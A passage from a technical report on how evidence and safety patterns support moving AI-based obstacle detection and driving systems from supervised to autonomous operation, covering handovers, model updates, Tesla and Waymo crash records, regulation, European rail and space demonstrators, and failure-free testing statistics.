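### Removing the supervisor

The table sets out what the owner of the example train should show before each step, and which earlier results lose their value afterwards.

| Step | Show first | No longer applies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the detector to the driver's display | Few misses and false alarms in silent running | Records of how well drivers work without it |
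| Let it brake while the driver watches | Rare false braking, and a driver who can still act in time | Trials in which the driver decided whether to brake |
| Add a new line, season or speed | Silent running in the new conditions | Error rates from the old conditions, where the new ones differ |
| Remove the driver | A replay of every intervention, a second channel, a tested fallback and cover for the driver's other duties | Collision rates from supervised running |

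The last step, to unsupervised operation, loses the most evidence. In a hypothetical supervised trial of 100,000 hours, there are no collisions and drivers intervene 40 times. Engineers replay each intervention in simulation and find that 36 were unnecessary, but that the train would have hit someone in the other four cases if the driver had not intervened. The trial's collision-free record is therefore not evidence that the train is safe without a driver. Tests of the detector, the hardware and the timing remain valid, provided that none of them depended on the driver as a fallback.

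### Handing over control during operation

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that the key criterion for a high level of automation in nuclear plants is whether control can pass between machine and person at an acceptable risk. They rule out full autonomy for now. In the UK, acceptable would mean that the risk is tolerably low and that reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

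A plant can be in danger even when its automatic and manual controllers both work correctly, because neither is fully in charge. For example, at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power plant, a transfer of control-rod control from automatic to manual was not properly completed in 2010, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

A handover therefore needs its own time budget. On the train, the budget depends on how much track the detector had checked before it failed. If *R* is the length of clear track ahead, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration, the time before the train must start braking is

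(R − v²/2a) / v.

With 1,200 m of clear track at 120 km/h, this is (1,200 − 794) / 33.3 ≈ 12 seconds. At 80 km/h it is about 38 seconds. In that time the system has to recognise the failure and alert someone, who must then understand the situation and take control. People have needed anything from a few seconds to many minutes to take over, so a remote operator looking after several trains might well miss a 12-second deadline.

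The safe design is to let the deadline trigger the brakes unless a person has completed the takeover:

1. A monitor detects that the network is unreliable, starts a timer and alerts the operator.
2. The existing controller stays in charge under a lower speed limit, if it still works well enough. Otherwise a simpler function takes over at once.
3. The operator confirms the takeover with a deliberate control action. Pilots do this aloud, Rushby notes, with "your airplane" and "my airplane".
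4. The old controller lets go only after this confirmation.
5. If the timer runs out first, the train brakes to a stop.

Several of the failures Mascherona and colleagues list violate this order. The machine may signal for help too late, or stop monitoring for problems before the takeover is complete. The person may take control without knowing the state of the plant, or hand it back while the original warning is still active.

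A handover to simpler software is faster but has a similar weakness. If the network was holding the brakes at half strength on a downhill slope and the backup controller starts from zero braking, the train will speed up during the handover. The backup should run continuously and track the current commands so that it can continue from them.

Stopping before a handover gives a person more time, but the handover can still cause harm. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analyst's review of US crash reports, counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no such crash.

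Sometimes a whole fleet has to go down a level. The robotaxi company Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path by another vehicle. A railway could set its criteria in advance, for example by deciding to put drivers back in every cab if the system misses one obstacle and nobody can explain why. It can only do this if it still employs enough people who know the route.

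### What a model update does to permission already granted

Permission to operate at a given level of autonomy is based on evidence about a particular version of the software. When engineers correct a few lines of conventional code, they can often show which functions the change could affect. But retraining a neural network may change all its parameters at once, so engineers cannot easily limit the new tests to one part.

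An updated detector can miss fewer obstacles overall but still miss some that the old version caught. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 recorded obstacles and the new one misses 80. The update may have fixed 50 of the old errors and introduced 30 others, perhaps all at one level crossing where the old version worked and drivers had stopped checking. Engineers should review these 30 individually before they approve the update.

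The new version can then run silently beside the old one, on the same trains and the same images. This makes the two versions easy to compare, but the new version's record of operating with real authority starts from zero. An owner who updates the network every month may never build a long record for any version. The owner can argue that successive versions are similar, but would need evidence for that too.

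Updates that only tighten a limit are easier to justify. In November 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that the Dutch vehicle authority RDW had approved changes Tesla requested to its supervised driving system. The system may now exceed the speed limit in Europe by at most 10%, down from 50%. Even so, the change affects how far earlier evidence applies. Tesla had defended the wider margin with 708 samples of its cars exceeding the limit, in which they almost always drove no faster than surrounding traffic. Under the new cap, they may more often be slower than the cars around them, which those samples do not cover.

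### Two routes to driverless cars

Tesla has gradually extended Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system that it sells to consumers. The system is at SAE Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. Waymo developed a driverless service for small areas and never sold an assistance system as a step towards it. Both companies now run driverless taxis.

The crash records for Tesla's and Waymo's cars use different definitions. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's count of major collisions for supervised driving in North America, and Electrek gives the figure for average US drivers that Tesla compares it with. For Tesla's robotaxis, Fortune (2026) and Motorhead count reports to the US road safety agency NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues read each report on Waymo's cars and kept only crashes that a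 reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo publishes its own injury figures and adjusts the human benchmark for the streets where its cars drive most.

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, customers supervising (Drive Tesla Canada, Electrek) | About 4.4 billion | 830 major collisions, one per 5.3 million miles | Average US driver: one per 660,000 miles |
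| Tesla robotaxis in Austin to mid-January 2026 (Fortune) | About 800,000 | 14, or one per 57,000 miles | Tesla's figure for human drivers: one minor collision per 229,000 miles |
| Tesla robotaxis without a monitor, to September 2026 (Motorhead) | Nearly 2 million | 24, or about one per 83,000 miles | None |
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | About 50 million | 64, or 1.28 per million miles | Human drivers in the same areas: 4.06 per million miles |
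| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles | Adjusted human benchmark: 3.77 per million miles |

#### Tesla's supervised record

Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it published for European approval, compares supervised Teslas with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Major collisions were 40 to 69% less frequent with the supervised system, depending on the type of road, which is an advantage of about 1.7 to 3.2 times. This comparison is fairer than the one in the first row, which suggests that supervised Teslas are eight times safer than the average driver.

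Tesla acknowledges that even this comparison could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers also decide when to use the system, and they may well drive manually in the situations where they trust it least. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of the company's November 2025 report, Koopman concludes that none of the report's headline claims withstand scrutiny and points out that the "US average" consists of much older cars.

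The supervised figures also measure the driver and the software together. Tesla says so, and argues that judging the system by its manoeuvres alone would ignore the driver's ability to take over. That is a fair defence of the supervised product, but it means the figures cannot support removing the driver. As a rough illustration, suppose every major collision began with a software error and drivers caught 95% of these errors. Without drivers, there would be a major collision every 265,000 miles, which is worse than the US average. The share that drivers actually catch is unknown, and knowing it would help more in deciding whether to remove them than another billion supervised miles.

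#### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. In July its AI chief told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends heavily on which crashes Tesla considers notable.

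The two mileage figures suggest that the crash rate fell, though the numbers are small. Motorhead describes a surge, with nine driverless crashes in August and six in September, and concludes that crashes rose faster than miles. But if both mileage figures are right, the fleet drove about 1.6 million miles in the ten weeks after Tesla's statement, four times as far as in the previous six months. It had at most 18 crashes in those ten weeks, or at most one per 90,000 miles, compared with at least one per 63,000 miles before.

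The robotaxi figures also don't establish that Tesla's cars are worse than human drivers, although Fortune's comparison implies it. The reports can include very minor contacts and crashes in which another car hit the robotaxi. Only 22% of the reported crashes among the driverless-capable cars that Teoh and colleagues studied were serious enough that a person might have told the police. The share is probably higher for Tesla's robotaxis, because they started operating at about the time NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. Someone would have to read Tesla's reports in the same way to find out.

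#### Waymo's record

Waymo's evidence is much stronger because an outside group reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. Over its longer record, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and about three crashes with serious injuries compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark.

Some of the difference in injuries arises because the car was empty in about half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a service safe. They limit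 their result to Waymo's current technology and locations, and Cruise failed after taking the same direct route.

### The dispute over the middle level

The best argument for supervised driving is that it helps people now. When Tesla published its European evidence, customers had driven more than 6.5 billion miles with its system, about 24 times Waymo's driverless total. Each of those miles could reveal a situation the developers had not thought of. If the driver and the software do catch each other's mistakes, a fleet of that size prevents many crashes long before any car is ready to drive alone.

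Tesla also disputes that its drivers stop paying attention. Its camera-based monitor had warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. If a driver ignores prolonged warnings, the car alerts them to take over immediately and then slows to a stop. In European tests, more than 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before a lane change, but these were Tesla engineering drivers who knew what they were there to do. A monitor can confirm that someone is looking at the road, but it is harder to measure whether they would react in time to an error that happens once a year. The Tempe crash is a reason to worry about supervisors who have seen the system succeed many times.

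The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, makes this objection publicly. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (April 2026) criticised the prospect of hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. Tesla's requested exemptions would let the car start manoeuvres without asking drivers to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can watch them. Another exemption would let it start a manoeuvre even while it is warning the driver for not paying attention, which is hard to reconcile with a safety argument that relies on the driver.

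Developers who take the direct route to full automation don't ask customers to supervise the system, but they still need supervisors during development. Waymo tested with hired drivers and did not sell a system at the middle level of autonomy. The Uber car in Tempe also belonged to a programme that aimed at full automation. Professional supervisors have shifts, training and managers who can watch the video, although Uber's managers rarely watched it.

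The two routes have also converged. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin with employees in the front seats and removed them about seven months later, much as a company on the direct route would, rather than simply switching its customers' cars to driverless operation. Elon Musk had said that safe unsupervised driving would require about 10 billion miles of driving data, up from his earlier figure of 6 billion. Electrek argues that reaching such a number does not by itself bring driverless operation any closer. A mileage target is a weak criterion for going up a level, because a system with any error rate can meet it.

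Supervised driving therefore seems most useful for collecting data and as a product in its own right, provided that drivers stay attentive. It does little to justify moving to the next level of autonomy. Going directly to autonomous operation produces less data, but more of that data describes the system that will eventually carry passengers.

### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case and run a safety management system, which auditors check. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

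A representative of Japan, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests (minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). A manufacturer therefore has to argue that the system is safe for each intended use, and would presumably have to extend that argument to extend a service to snow or motorways. The approach is flexible, but it depends on regulators who can recognise a weak safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

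Supervised systems in Europe fall under a separate rule, UN Regulation 171. Tesla considers its neural network incompatible with parts of that rule and has applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. The Netherlands approved the system first, and customers in five European countries were using it by September. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, expected the decisive EU vote on 6 October. In late November, Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported a postponement to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), dated 1 December, describes a vote on 15 December only as possible.

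In aviation, the comparable step is single-pilot cruise. EASA has postponed its decision on this to 2030. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure should not be expected during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby's staged argument is a way to build confidence that a type will meet that goal while its fleet is still small, without lowering the goal.

The United States requires companies to report crashes of automated cars but not how far the cars have driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its competitors. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation. Without separate figures, a regulator cannot tell whether crashes became more frequent after a company removed its supervisors.

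## Tests of staged patterns in rail, space and road systems

Crash records like Waymo's cover the whole vehicle, so engineers can't use them to tell which protection prevented a crash. To test a safety pattern directly, they usually run the AI and its protections in a simulator, disturb something on purpose and record whether the system reaches a safe state. Several European projects have done this for trains, spacecraft and cars, but few have published figures.

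### SAFEXPLAIN's three demonstrators

AIKO demonstrated its docking system live at a SAFEXPLAIN event in September 2025. The system followed Safety Pattern 2 and ran on a Jetson Orin AGX during a simulated approach to a satellite. The team added sensor noise, delayed some images and altered the neural network. AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly.

These disturbances probably test different checks, such as time stamps for late images and checksums for an altered network. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the blocks work together and react to faults their designers expected.

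AIKO's diagnostics caught every injected anomaly, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable, because AIKO does not report how many anomalies it injected, how severe they were or how often the diagnostics raised false alarms. If the team injected ten, diagnostics that catch only 80% of anomalies would catch all ten about one time in nine. Diagnostics that raised an alarm on every image would also have caught them all. Severity matters because heavy noise is easy to detect, while slight noise that shifts the distance estimate by half a metre may be harder to detect and more dangerous.

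Docking images are also hard to interpret when the system has no fault. SAFEXPLAIN's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023) describes low-resolution greyscale images with changing light and sometimes the Earth or another object in the background. Any of these could mislead the network even when the diagnostics find no late image or altered parameter.

SAFEXPLAIN's *Enabling self-driving cars to use advanced-AI functionalities safely* (2023) describes a plan for an automotive system that would detect road users, estimate their distance and predict their paths. The finished demonstrator runs in the driving simulator CARLA. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), one program detects lanes and objects, another applies fixed rules to decide when to warn or brake, and a third monitors the quality of the detections. The description names no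 safety pattern and gives no counts of collisions, missed road users or needless braking. Because conventional rules control the brakes, the design resembles bounded operation, at least if the rules have some input besides the network's detections.

The rail case is the most ambitious. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a plan to test a pattern for completely autonomous trains, in which AI detects people and obstacles on the track and in the doorways. IKERLAN planned to simulate the inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment. Detection and false-alarm rates for this case do not appear to be public. The project deliverables listed on CORDIS include an early assessment of moving the case studies to their new platform, but no final evaluation of any case study.

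### An assessment of the rail demonstrator's process

Researchers assessed how the rail demonstrator was developed. *Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025) compares SAFEXPLAIN's development process with Automotive SPICE (ASPICE), a model that the car industry uses to judge how well suppliers develop software. ASPICE 4.0 includes processes for machine learning. The comparison found that the two lifecycles were strongly compatible, with some limitations, but that matching them at a high level was not enough and individual practices and documents would still need to be compared.

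A manufacturer that already works to ASPICE could therefore probably adopt AI-FSM without starting again. But this evidence covers only the development process, and a team with complete records could still have built a detector that misses one person in five.

### The scenario catalogue

exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) defines test situations for SAFEXPLAIN's automotive, railway and aerospace cases. Each scenario describes how the intended function works when a specific situation occurs. The title takes the term "triggering condition" from ISO 21448. The project also announced that its final demonstrators would have scenarios and test suites based on the operational design domain, as insideHPC reported.

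Engineers typically build such a catalogue by listing the conditions in the operational design domain, varying them, and identifying which could expose a weakness. They then write down the correct reaction for each scenario. For the train doors, one scenario might be a person in a dark coat standing in a doorway at night. The door must stay open and the train must not start.

Four light levels, five kinds of weather, six types of obstacle and three distances already give 360 scenarios. Testers often take a shortcut and cover every pair of values at least once, which requires only about 30 scenarios. But if the detector fails only when low sun, wet rails and a person lying down occur together, those 30 may not include that combination. More fundamentally, the catalogue contains only conditions that someone thought of.

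### safe.trAIn's driverless regional train

The safe.trAIn project started directly with autonomous operation. Zeller describes a perception system that applies both AI and conventional detectors to lidar and camera data. A track detector and a digital map help determine whether an object is in the train's path, and monitors supervise the components and the whole system.

The project's target is to miss about 1% of obstacles, which it treats as a 1% probability of failure on demand. It chose this measure over failures per hour because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. The two measures give very different impressions. If a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the target allows

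0.01 misses per obstacle × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour = 10⁻⁶ misses per hour,

which is a thousand times the 10⁻⁹ per hour expected of the most critical systems. This may explain why the choice caused controversy, as Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility mentions in a talk summary for the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (2025). The project's justification is that the system only has to be as good as the driver overall. Drivers are nowhere near 10⁻⁹ either, since they cannot avoid most collisions even in good visibility.

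Whether a detector misses 1% of obstacles also depends on which obstacles count. It might find 99% of people within 240 m but only 70% of those at 800 m, where a driver would see nobody. Zeller explains that the team would use the definition of the safety function to judge hits and misses across a set of scenarios, but reports no measured value.

One of the project's tests examined whether a network based its correct answers on the right evidence. The team measured how strongly the network's "obstacle" category relied on two concepts, a vehicle on the track and a person on the track. The scores were identical, and the team concluded that the network was relying on a context the two concepts shared. If that context is the track around the object, the network could do well on ordinary test images and still fail to detect a person in an unusual place.

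Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, went through 22 concerns that could undermine the safety argument. They identify suitable methods for 17 of them, such as robustness tests and checks on labels. For four others, the project could not demonstrate a solution:

- differences between synthetic and real data
- unreliability in corner cases
- uncertainty in the network's predictions
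- data drift, meaning that operating conditions change over time

The first two affect the tests themselves, because safe.trAIn relied on a "virtual test field" to evaluate its designs. Simulation is most useful for rare scenes, such as a child lying on the track at dusk, because few real recordings of them can be collected. The lack of recordings also makes it hard to check that the simulated scene resembles a real one. If a detector finds 99% of simulated people but 95% of real ones, it misses people five times as often in reality as in the tests.

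Zeller and Schnitzer set aside the remaining concern, that the obstacles themselves might change, because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. But a train may run for 30 years, and other obstacles can change in that time. A detector trained before e-scooters became common would have had none in its training data.

The safety pattern received less testing than the detectors. Kilian calls the system-level measures important "despite the currently limited evaluations" and recommends keeping the overall design fairly simple. At the same seminar, Carsten Thomas and Philipp Jaß of HTW Berlin presented a test of one possible measure. Three different networks mark the track in an image. A majority vote on each pixel improved accuracy, and combining the networks' confidence values made errors easier to detect.

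### KI-LOK's shunting yard

KI-LOK, another German project, tested one function with several combinations of protections. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues simulated a train that drives itself through a small shunting yard and reads the signals with a neural network. A formal model, written in the mathematical language B, tracks the train and the signals. At each step, the simulator selects a video image that matches the model's current state and passes it to the network. Then either the train moves forward (a 75% chance) or something in the yard changes, such as a signal (25%).

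The researchers added two protections:

- The safety shield knows where the signals are. It ignores detections anywhere else and stops the train if the network finds no signal where there should be one.
- The certificate checker cuts the detected signal out of the image and uses conventional image processing to look for the expected features. If it cannot find them, it rejects the detection.

They ran 500 simulations for each of six combinations. The distances are in the model's own units.

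| Certificate checker | Safe runs, no shield | Distance, no shield | Safe runs, with shield | Distance, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 100% | 6 | 82.8% | 248 |
| On, except for stop signals | 100% | 6 | 80.4% | 247 |
| On for all signals | 63.2% | 221 | 63.0% | 217 |

The trains with perfect safety records barely moved, because false stop signals halted them. With the shield, the train travelled much further but got into a dangerous situation in 17% of runs. Adding the checker for all signals eliminated false detections, but the share of dangerous runs rose to 37%.

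Gruteser and colleagues traced this to the following sequence. The network correctly detects a signal that lets the train proceed, and the signal then changes to stop. The network detects the change, but the checker wrongly rejects the detection. The shield protects only against signals the network never found, and the network had already found this one, so the shield does not intervene and the train passes the signal at stop.

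The checker saves time when it rejects a false stop signal, but it can cause a collision when it rejects a real one. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the checker, the share of safe runs rose again to 80.4%. The remaining gap to 82.8% is small enough to be due to chance in 500 runs.

This is probably the most useful result for incremental patterns from any of these projects. Each protection had a sensible purpose, but the two together did worse than the shield alone. Engineers therefore cannot assume that adding protections to a pattern makes it safer. They have to test the whole combination, including cases where one protection changes another's input.

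The percentages have little value for a real railway. The network produced many errors, and even the best setup that made progress was far too dangerous to use. The simulator also drew images at random from a collection, so errors did not persist from one image to the next, although they often would on a real approach. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet simulated real train journeys.

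CLEARSY (2026) describes a similar division of work for measuring how much track ahead is free. A neural network proposes the path of the rails, and conventional software checks it against the camera's geometry and the 1,435 mm spacing of the rails. The system is meant never to report more free track than there is. The developers trained the network on 650 images from a train simulation game, and it was about 90% accurate. That would be far too low without a check, but in this design a wrong path should only shorten the reported distance, provided the conventional software catches it. A person lying between the rails would be a good test of that check, since both rails might remain visible.

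### Fault injection in a highway pilot

A highway pilot drives a car on the motorway without supervision, so after a fault it has to keep driving or stop safely by itself. In *A Toolchain for Synthesizing and Validating Safety Architectures*, Dantas, Munaro and colleagues (2023) developed software that works out the structure of a safety pattern and the logic for switching between channels, then checks the design by injecting faults in simulation. One pattern they discuss is the heterogeneous duplex, in which two different channels run side by side, one as the backup.

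The method was tested on an industrial highway pilot, but the data are not public, so the tests are better evidence for the method than for the safety of the vehicle. The main advantage of simulation here is that engineers can inject the same fault at every moment of a manoeuvre. This matters because a fault that is harmless on a straight road may be dangerous halfway through a lane change.

Timing needs separate tests because a switch to the backup can happen in the right order but too late. If a car's main channel fails at 120 km/h and the backup takes half a second to start steering, the car travels about 17 m in that time. If it is pointing 2° away from the direction of the lane, it also drifts about 0.6 m sideways. The backup then has to correct an error that may be larger than its designers expected.

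Munaro and Muntean (2022) argue in *Early Assessment of System-Level Safety Mechanisms through Co-Simulation-based Fault Injection* that conventional safety analyses represent time too coarsely to reveal such problems. Their simulation searches for faults that make the controlled vehicle unstable. It connects models from different suppliers without revealing their inner workings, which suppliers in this industry guard. The results depend on the delays engineers put into the models, so engineers must also measure those delays on the real computer.

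*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four highway pilot architectures without running any driving software. It assigns failure rates to the components and calculates how likely each system is to keep working, stop safely or become unsafe. In the design that uses a vote among three channels, a failed channel either goes silent or sends wrong commands. Two wrong channels that agree can outvote the correct one, and a single wrong channel can control the car if the other two are silent. If three working channels disagree, the car performs a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance.

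Such a model is good for comparing designs because engineers can vary one assumption at a time, but those assumptions also limit what it can show. Drago and colleagues assume that simple components such as voters fail independently and only by going silent, and that failure rates stay constant. Constant rates are a common approximation for electronics but fit perception errors badly, because these errors cluster in conditions such as fog.

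### Trials on real track

The SMART2 project tested obstacle detection on a 5-kilometre stretch of track in Serbia, with obstacles such as a bicycle on a level crossing and a fallen tree. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains* reports that the system detected obstacles at well over 2 km. At that range, the train in its example would have about 36 seconds before it had to brake. The system combined a detector on the train with two other subsystems at strategic points along the track, and cloud software interpreted the data. The long range therefore probably depends on equipment near the obstacle and a working data link, and a railway would have to provide both along the whole line.

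A larger European programme has focused on whether the parts of a driverless train work together. Gurnik, Matowicki and Novak (2026) describe preparations for a 2026 demonstration on a regional line, with modules from several suppliers. R2DATO's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) describes a demonstrator that is based on a shared specification for GoA 3 and 4 and follows tests in late 2023. This work can show whether the specification is mature enough to build from, but it tests the train's fallback only if someone deliberately causes a failure during the journey.

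Long trials in ordinary traffic could provide something that fault injection cannot, which is an estimate of how often unforeseen situations occur. Suppose a detector in shadow mode records 2,000 encounters with people, animals and objects near the track, and engineers sort them into types. If 20 of the types occur exactly once, a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new type at

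20 / 2,000 = 1%.

This works only if the recorder also captures encounters that the detector misses, and if future traffic resembles the traffic in the trial. In a fault-injection test, the designers choose every case, so the number of surprises provides no information about the railway.

### One function at every level

No published test appears to have taken one function through assisted, bounded and autonomous operation in turn. Agirre and colleagues come closest by applying their reference architecture to all three patterns on the same type of computer. Their work supports the idea that the patterns can share a design, but it does not show how one detector's behaviour changes as its authority grows.

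In SAFEXPLAIN's demonstrators, different applications represent different levels. The docking system is at the middle level, while the rail case was planned as fully autonomous. The Core Demo used a middle-level pattern for all three domains but gave the AI other tasks, such as detecting anomalies in railway signalling. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) describes its examples as "toy" examples. According to CORDIS, the project had applied only some of its architectures to an internal case study by March 2024.

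The levels are hard to compare because they were tested on different tasks. If the rail system missed more hazards than the docking system, nobody could tell whether the higher level of autonomy or the harder task was responsible. KI-LOK avoids part of this problem by keeping the task the same while the protections change, but its AI has the same role in every run.

A staged test on the example train would take fairly little work. Engineers could simulate 200 approaches to an obstacle, repeating each one with ten different faults under each of the three patterns. They would check that each fault, such as a frozen camera, produces the reaction the pattern requires. At 48 seconds per approach, the 6,000 runs would take 80 hours of simulated driving. The assisted runs account for about 27 of those hours and would need real drivers in a train simulator, ideally several, who don't know when the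 next fault is coming.

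## How much evidence each level needs

The 80-hour test could reveal whether the example train reacts correctly to a frozen camera, but it would give almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million hours. Whether this limitation matters depends on the detector's role.

Suppose a train encounters a person on the track once every 10,000 hours. A detector that advises an attentive driver can be worth having even if it misses one person in ten, and about 30 test encounters without a miss would support that miss rate. If the detector replaces the driver and the railway tolerates one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the detector can miss at most one person in 1,000. Even if the network and test results are unchanged, 30 encounters are now far too few, because the allowed miss rate is 100 times lower.

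Because the advisory detector's safety argument relies on the driver, the railway also has to run trials with drivers, which the autonomous detector does not need.

### Failure-free test time

Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant rate *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). Engineers usually choose *T* so that a system with rate *r* would get through the test without a failure only 5% of the time:

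e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

A target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours requires 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need 60 years to reach that total. For the 10⁻⁹ per hour expected of the most critical systems, the same fleet would need 6,000 years. If one dangerous failure happens during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7/r hours, where r is the target failure rate per hour. For the first target, that would take the fleet about 95 years.

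*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence of this kind means a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The result is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the train is safe enough.

The track is empty for most of those 30 million hours. The same formula works per encounter with a person, so showing that a detector misses no more than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Engineers could stage ten a day on a test track and finish in 300 days. But they would be choosing the encounters, so the result holds only if the mix of distances, postures and weather resembles the mix in service.

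The choice of target matters as much as the method. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports proposed targets for automated driving functions ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. It also points out that simple assumptions about human error make drivers look far more reliable at detecting obstacles than recent studies do. A railway that bases its target on those assumptions could require decades of testing to demonstrate a performance that no driver achieves.

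### What the calculation assumes

The system must stay the same throughout the test. If the owner installs a new network every year, each version gets at most 500,000 hours, which is only enough to support a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 60 times too high. Sometimes the owner does not control the updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice.

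The trial conditions must also be representative of later service. Suppose fog makes up 2% of the trial hours but 10% of the hours in service. If dangerous failures happen only in fog, their rate in service will be five times their rate in the trial.

The formula also treats failures as independent. The detector processes 36,000 images an hour, but successive images show almost the same scene, so they amount to far fewer than 36,000 independent tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence as at best an approximation for a monitor that makes repeated decisions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead uses a model in which one failure can change the chance that the next test fails.

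Finally, someone has to recognise each failure. If the train brakes for a shape on the track and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers can replay the intervention in simulation, but Salako and Muhammad warn that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive.

### Adding prior evidence

Engineers already have some evidence about a system before a 60-year test begins, such as design reviews and simulations. Bayesian methods use this evidence to set an initial degree of belief, then update it with the operating record. But standard Bayesian calculations need a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify such a detailed belief.

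Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior distribution. For example, an assessor might state only that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The method then uses whichever prior distribution fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer.

For a failure-free record, that worst case is simple. There is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that it is just above the tolerable 10⁻⁷. The odds in favour of the good system start at 9 to 1. Every failure-free hour improves them slightly, because a bad system would be more likely to have failed by then. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so

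9 × e^((10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁹)T) = 19,

which gives T ≈ 7.5 million hours. The fleet now needs 15 years instead of 60. Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free hours needed | Years for 100 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million | 104 |
| 50% | 30 million | 59 |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 15 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car causes no more fatal accidents than human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatal accident. Their method needs 69 million with a strong prior belief and 476 million with a weak one.

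The main danger is in the last row of the table, where an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no tests, so the claim rests entirely on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults. There may be enough history to estimate this for a conventional safety monitor, but there is hardly any for neural networks that watch railway tracks.

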